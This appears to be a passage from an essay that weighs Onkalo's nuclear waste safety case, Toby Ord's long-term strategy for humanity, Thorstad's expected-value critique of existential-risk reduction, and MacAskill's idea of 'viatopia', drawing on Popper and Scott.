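Ialenti did fieldwork from 2012 to 2014 among the people who wrote and reviewed Onkalo's "safety case", the collection of reports arguing that the repository will be safe. *Deep Time Reckoning* (2020) describes how these experts worked out many possible futures, including ones in which canisters fail early, and asked how much radiation would reach people in each. They did not claim to know what Finland will be like in the distant future.

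Researchers studied similar cases when they could not observe the conditions a repository would face. Some went to Greenland to see how water moves under an ice sheet, because Finland may one day have one. Others examined a bronze cannon from the *Kronan*, a Swedish warship that sank in 1676, to see how metal made mostly of copper corrodes in wet clay. The cannon had corroded very little in about 300 years, but the canisters have to last more than 300 times as long, in different clay and different water.

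Where no comparison was useful, the experts may assume under the regulations that future people will eat, drink and live much as people do now. For the first several thousand years, they have to show that even the most exposed people would receive no more than 0.1 millisieverts a year, a small fraction of the natural background. After that, the limits apply to how much radioactivity leaves the rock, because nobody can say who would be living above it. This is an honest way to treat ignorance, but it means that the later part of the safety case contains no estimate of harm to people.

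Ialenti found that a project meant to outlast every institution could lose part of the knowledge it relied on when one planner died. In a 2017 article for *Physics Today*, he wrote that a leading expert, whom he called Seppo, had died before the fieldwork began, and that colleagues were still learning to manage without him.

STUK treats the safety case as open to revision. Its *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026) says that Posiva must update the safety case within ten years, and STUK's project manager, Antti Tynkkynen, expects to learn from the first years of operation. If the canisters or clay perform worse than expected, Posiva can change the later ones and may still be able to recover the earlier ones. After closure, recovering them would require digging the repository open again.

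### How burial does on the three rules

Deep burial satisfies one of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes very well, but only after the repository is closed. Copper, clay and rock will then contain the waste, and people will only have to avoid drilling into it. Until then, the result depends on the people who pack the drums and weld the lids.

Nuclear waste burial does worst on clear criteria for success. Astronomers could measure the change in Dimorphos's orbit within weeks of DART's impact, but nobody alive will learn whether Onkalo works. A regulator can check the safety case against the law and inspect the welds, but cannot check the forecast for the year 50,000 against what happens, so disputes about copper corrosion can go on for decades.

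The technical core of Onkalo is somewhere in between. Miners, welders and drillers have long experience with each part, but nobody has yet run the whole system with real fuel. By this rule, Posiva can reasonably promise to bury the canisters, but should make more modest claims about their condition in 100,000 years.

The rules again take the problem as given. For Posiva, the problem is where to put 6,500 tonnes of uranium, which has to go somewhere whatever anyone thinks of nuclear power. Many opponents of repositories are more concerned with whether to go on producing waste, and they fear that a licensed repository will make it easier to justify producing more. The Finnish climate minister, Sari Multala, gave them some reason for that fear when she welcomed Onkalo's licence and said that Finland's safety culture "underpins the production of clean energy".

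## Toby Ord's plan for humanity's long-term future

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord sets out a "grand strategy for humanity" that covers the whole of humanity for as long as it might survive. Its scope is much wider than that of Onkalo, whose engineers had to think 100,000 years ahead, but only about one kind of waste in one piece of rock. Ord does not describe an ideal society, which is where most grand plans begin, although the phrase "grand strategy for humanity" sounds like solutionism on the largest possible scale.

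### Security, reflection, potential

Ord believes that people's power to destroy themselves has grown much faster than their wisdom to handle it. The first stage of his plan is therefore to reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, an essay on the EA Forum, quotes his account at length. He says people must deal with the dangers of the next few decades and also build lasting safeguards against dangers nobody has foreseen. He compares this to putting out the latest fire and then making sure fire never again poses a serious threat.

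Ord does not expect existential risk to reach zero, and thinks trying to eliminate it could backfire. But he does not think a low, constant risk is enough, because at 1% per century humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only a twentieth of the time it has already existed. He would like each century to be safer than the one before. If people cut the risk by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the risks of all future centuries would add up to 10%, and humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

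This kind of security consists of continual maintenance, so Schuster and Woods's criticism of permanent solutions only partly applies to it. It is also extremely demanding, because after 44 such cuts the total risk would have to be below 1 in 10,000 per century, which is Ord's estimate for natural dangers alone. By then, people would need protection from most asteroids and supervolcanoes, and could pose hardly any danger to themselves.

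The second stage is the "long reflection". With the immediate danger past, people would take their time to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. Meanwhile, they could continue with projects that were minor or plainly good. Ord guesses that this would be worth "centuries (or more)", in a note quoted by *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post about the idea. William MacAskill, who has promoted the idea with Ord, has imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years and, on another occasion, suggested perhaps a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects these remarks. If people still disagreed at the end, they would look for a compromise. Ord mentions that they might divide the galaxies between different views of the good.

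Ord estimates that humanity would lose very little from the delay itself. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of our reach, but each year's loss is only about one part in five billion of what humanity could achieve, so the loss over 10,000 years of reflection would be one part in 500,000. The risk of catastrophe in the meantime is much larger. If it were 0.01% per century, it would total about 1% over 10,000 years and 63% over a million. MacAskill's longer figure makes sense only if people first reduce the risk far below that rate.

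Ord's third stage is to achieve humanity's potential, whatever the reflection finds that to be. But he evidently thinks some moral questions can be decided without waiting centuries. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from the book in the magazine Root Quarterly, he writes that people must end persecution and the suffering of animals in the modern meat industry.

### Settling other planets

Many writers on extinction, along with Elon Musk and others, hope that settling other planets would make humanity safe. Ord accepts this only for dangers that strike each place independently. Suppose humanity lived on ten worlds, and each had an independent 10% chance of being wiped out in a given century. The chance of losing all ten would be 1 in 10 billion. But if there were also a 5% chance that some danger would spread to every world and wipe them all out, the total risk would be about 5%, and settling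 more worlds could not bring it below that.

Ord thinks many of the worst dangers can spread from one planet to others. Disease, war or tyranny on one planet makes the same problem somewhat more likely on the others. A hostile AI system would probably reach all of them, and so would vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would destroy everything it passed through.

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) uses Ord's estimates to show how little space settlement would help at first. Natural dangers make up so little of Ord's total risk estimate of 1 in 6 that removing them all would lower it by less than a thousandth. Thorstad also doubts that a superintelligence capable of taking over the whole Earth could be stopped by a few colonists on Mars.

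Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that a dangerous AI system or ideology can travel to another world only if somebody there receives it, so a settlement that kept to itself might escape. That could work for a colony around another star, which would have years of warning. Thorstad answers that such colonies are many millennia away. Settlement would be most useful late in Ord's plan, when people had already greatly reduced the risks they create and asteroids and volcanoes accounted for a large share of the remaining risk.

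### Popper, Scott and a goal left open

The philosopher Karl Popper criticized large plans for society in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), long before anyone used the word "solutionism". He contrasted the "utopian engineer", who decides what the ideal society would be and then rebuilds everything to reach it, with the "piecemeal engineer", who fights the worst evils of the day one at a time. Popper preferred piecemeal engineering because people learn from it, whereas someone who changes a whole society at once cannot tell which change caused which result. People also disagree about the ideal, so the utopian planner ends up silencing opponents, and the rebuilding takes so long that the ideal may change before the work is finished.

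James Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that plans go wrong in practice when officials simplify a place to count and control it, then remake the place to fit the simplification. His opening example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber, so they replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce, all the same age, and cleared the undergrowth. The first planting grew very well, drawing on soil that the old forest had built up. But spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the damage became clear only with the second planting, roughly a century later. Yields in later plantings commonly fell by 20% to 30%. Villagers had meanwhile lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the foresters' tables.

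Popper's doubts about ideal societies hardly apply to Ord, who shares them. Much of Ord's first stage is what Popper called piecemeal engineering. Nearly everyone would recognise extinction as an evil, and people can work on vaccines without a picture of the perfect society. Scott himself advised planners to take small steps, prefer reversible changes and expect surprises. This advice is close to the purpose of the long reflection and to French law on burying nuclear waste.

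The problem of learning is more serious for the lasting safeguards, which Ord says will involve "major changes to our norms and institutions". The foresters could measure a second crop, but people might not find out for a very long time whether these safeguards had worked. Humanity has a 90% chance of getting through a thousand years without a catastrophe if the risk is 1% per century, and a 99% chance if it is 0.1%. After surviving a thousand years, people would therefore have almost no evidence about which risk they had faced.

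Popper's worry about power applies most to the second stage. For centuries, somebody would have to stop every government and company from doing anything irreversible. *Long reflection*, an entry in the EA Forum's encyclopedia, reports an objection from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson that people could not reach security without first making the decisions they were supposed to leave for the reflection. Setting up a world government to prevent catastrophes, for example, would largely settle how humanity should govern itself. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, gives the example of human enhancement. MacAskill has imagined that the people reflecting might have artificially improved minds, but whether to alter humans this way is one of the main questions they would have to answer.

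*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restrictions on physical progress could also harm the reflection itself, by undermining people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This is a guess about a society that has never existed, but people have often changed their moral views after living in a new way, not only after arguing about them.

*Reading List Preview* asks who Ord means by "we". Ord compares the long reflection with the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time took no part. The blogger fears that people who had reflected for a long time would blame disagreement on a lack of reflection, and lose sympathy with anyone who still disagreed. Scott found the same attitude among planners who thought farmers had nothing to teach them.

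Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, makes a different objection to leaving the goal open. Many people argue that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide what to do with the future. Gloor points out that this helps only if wise and compassionate people are in charge by then, and if they are, most bad futures have already been avoided. He is more afraid of futures that go wrong by accident, before anybody has made a considered choice. Someone who shares that fear will want to work on preventing those accidents now, and cannot treat survival as a first step that suits every moral view equally.

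Gorichanaz (2024), in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, argues for working piece by piece. The model is architect Christopher Alexander's plan for the University of Oregon, in which the campus was to grow through many small projects instead of following a fixed map. Gorichanaz accuses longtermists of implying one-size-fits-all solutions, and also complains that MacAskill's practical advice comes down to things like eating less meat, choosing a worthwhile career and joining campaigns. It is hard to make both complaints about the same advice, because eating less meat takes little hubris, and the accusation of hubris fits Ord's worldwide institutions much better.

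### Thorstad's calculation

Ord and others argue that because the future could be so vast, even a slight reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost anything else people could do. Thorstad tests this with a simple model, adapted from Ord's own. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

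*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the future, again, or *v*/*r* in total. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk.

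With *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%, for example, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 2% of 5*v*, or 0.1*v*. If the risk were 2%, the same proportional cut would raise the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, but survival would be worth 50*v*, so the gain would still be 0.1*v*. A higher risk increases the number of percentage points removed by the cut, but it reduces the value of survival by the same factor.

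A tenth of the value of a century of all human life is still enormous, and Thorstad accepts that preventing catastrophes may be well worth the money. But nobody expects one project to remove a tenth of the risk. A project that cut the risk by one trillionth would gain a trillionth of *v*, and he thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000*v*, and the same two-point reduction in risk gains 200*v*. Thorstad calls the belief that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level the "time of perils hypothesis". The table shows the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% for a given number of centuries, including this one, and then falls. The figures are Thorstad's,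 except those for a single dangerous century, which follow from his formula.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

The gain is very large only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad draws an analogy with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend almost everything on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

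He also tries assumptions more favorable to Ord. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth 10*v*, and the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% gains 0.5*v*. Alternatively, if people could cut the risk by 10% in every future century, they would gain about 0.56*v*. Even a 90% cut in every century would gain only 45*v*, because the remaining risk of 2% per century would still destroy humanity before very long.

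The argument that reducing existential risk has astronomical value therefore depends on a deep and lasting reduction, which critics such as Schuster and Woods doubt anyone can achieve. The higher researchers think the present risk is, the more their argument depends on this reduction. Someone who already put the risk at 0.01% per century would expect a long future without having to believe that humanity was about to become two thousand times safer.

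### Whether risk can fall and stay low

Ord gives two reasons to expect that it can. First, some work reduces risk in many centuries at once. If people learn how catastrophes happen, or set up an institution that manages new dangers well, their successors start from a better position, and the same effort each century could keep the risk falling. Second, the number of dangerous technologies to invent may be limited. If people reach a technological ceiling, they will stop adding new risks to the old ones.

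Both are possible, but neither explains why risk should fall soon. In Thorstad's table, a ten-century delay removes most of the value, and the ceiling could be thousands of years away. Lasting institutions are rare, and even one that removed all risk for three centuries would gain only 3*v* in Thorstad's model if the danger then returned.

Ord also hopes that humanity will acquire "civilisational virtues" such as patience and unity. Thorstad complains that Ord doesn't say how this would happen or how much safer it would make us. As for unity, he argues that if a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. I don't think this is fair to Ord. A united world would have more reason to prevent a nuclear war, but it would also have no rival states to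 fight one. How far the risk would fall depends on how much of it comes from rivalry between states, which Thorstad's calculation doesn't include.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so it becomes rational for them to spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas Ord and others mostly fear new technology. He also objects that the model assumes societies spend their money optimally. In reality, each country would like the others to pay for safety, because it benefits whether or not it contributes. Spending on safety can also add danger, and Thorstad gives asteroid deflection as an example. He doesn't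 address the hope that a superintelligence would manage the other risks, because assessing it would take another paper.

A better reply is that nobody can be certain the danger will last. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Even a small chance of lasting safety can greatly increase the expected gain from reducing risk. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after this century and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%, the expected gain from a 10% cut is 0.01 × 200*v* + 0.99 × 0.1*v*, or about 2.1*v*, which is 21 times the gain if the danger were certain to last.

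This rescues some of Ord's case, but nearly all of the 2.1*v* comes from the one case in a hundred in which everything turns out well. Someone could make the number as large as they liked by giving, say, a one-in-a-million chance to a future ten million times safer still. This is the "Pascal's mugging" problem that Price had to answer, and here no expert can say which small probabilities should count, because nobody has any experience of a civilisation that became safe.

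### The case without the distant future

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books asked how much people alive today should sacrifice for Ord's long-term future, and thought he had not explained it. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think governments can avoid the question for most purposes. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in existential risk. Voters would not accept this, and Shulman and Thornley do not think a democracy should do it. They argue that the interests of people alive now already justify much more prevention than governments fund.

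One calculation starts with Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. If such an event killed at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

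If the United States could reduce this 1% risk by a tenth, it would save about 340,000 American lives in expectation. At the usual value of about $9 million per life, that is worth about $3 trillion, without counting people abroad or not yet born. The measures Shulman and Thornley have in mind include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of virus, and safer laboratories.

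The argument's weak point is its 1% risk estimate, which comes almost entirely from one philosopher's judgement about events that have never happened. More than half of it concerns AI. But even if the true risk were a hundredth of that estimate, cutting it by a tenth would still be worth $30 billion to Americans, enough to pay for better laboratory training though not for a vast programme. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also has to include the harm a remedy does. An official who counted the lives saved by surveillance but not the loss of privacy would get a misleading answer, and there is no agreed price for privacy.

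Shulman and Thornley's case avoids most of the problems with Ord's plan, since a vaccine that works for thirty years is worth buying even if the danger returns afterwards. They claim that funding such measures would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would. This is plausible if the cheapest measures provide most of the reduction. Some measures longtermists want would not be funded, such as refuges to help civilisation recover from a disaster, because they would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think that longtermists should try to persuade the public to pay for these, and that governments should fund them only as far as the public is willing.

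### A good starting position instead of a utopia

MacAskill's recent work is about the later stages of the plan. In *Better Futures* (2025), he argues that people should work on making the future good as well as on surviving to see it. A nearly ideal future would be easy to miss, because its value may depend on many things at once. If its value were the product of ten factors, and people achieved 80% of what was possible on each, they would reach only 11% of the best outcome. He has often mentioned Aristotle, who thought about ethics more carefully than almost anyone and still defended slavery, and people today are probably making mistakes just as bad.

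In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill concludes that nobody should try to work out the ideal future yet. He uses "viatopia" to mean a society that doesn't know its destination but is well placed to find and reach a good one. He compares it to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but knows that an education will be useful. The long reflection would be one possible form of viatopia. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk and institutions in which better arguments tend to win.

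MacAskill presents this as a third way between utopianism and what Popper called piecemeal engineering. He thinks that people who solved urgent problems one by one would still not know whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to prepare. But he makes Popper's position sound narrower than it was. Popper allowed planners to have a view of where society should go, but wanted them to act in steps small enough to correct. A government could apply that to AI by slowing development until it had learned what the last step did.

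The list is also less neutral than MacAskill intends. He models it on John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which a rational person would want whatever else they wanted. Abundance and advanced technology would help with many purposes, but not all. Rupert Read, who wants less technological power and more small farms, would regard part of the list as the problem. So would anyone who hoped for a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without inventing much, a future that Bostrom's definition counts as a catastrophe. MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, which would make any mistake in them harder to correct.

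In an EA Forum discussion titled *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim for*, one reader asked for examples in which viatopia and piecemeal reform would recommend different actions. The question is fair because a piecemeal reformer would also want less war and less catastrophic risk. The same reader suggested that markets might be the best route to viatopia if governments broke up monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. "No easy task, but at least it is well-defined," the reader wrote, which comes close to admitting solutionism. Another reader pointed out that the economic theorem behind the suggestion guarantees only that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. A world with one very happy person and 8 billion miserable ones could meet that condition. The first reader agreed that redistribution would also be important, which makes the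 task much less well defined.

In a 2026 interview, summarised in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares viatopia to the American constitutional convention, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room to experiment with the results. The delegates of 1787 also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and made that clause impossible to amend until then. No enslaved person had a seat at the convention. Later generations used the amendment process to abolish slavery, but only after a civil war.
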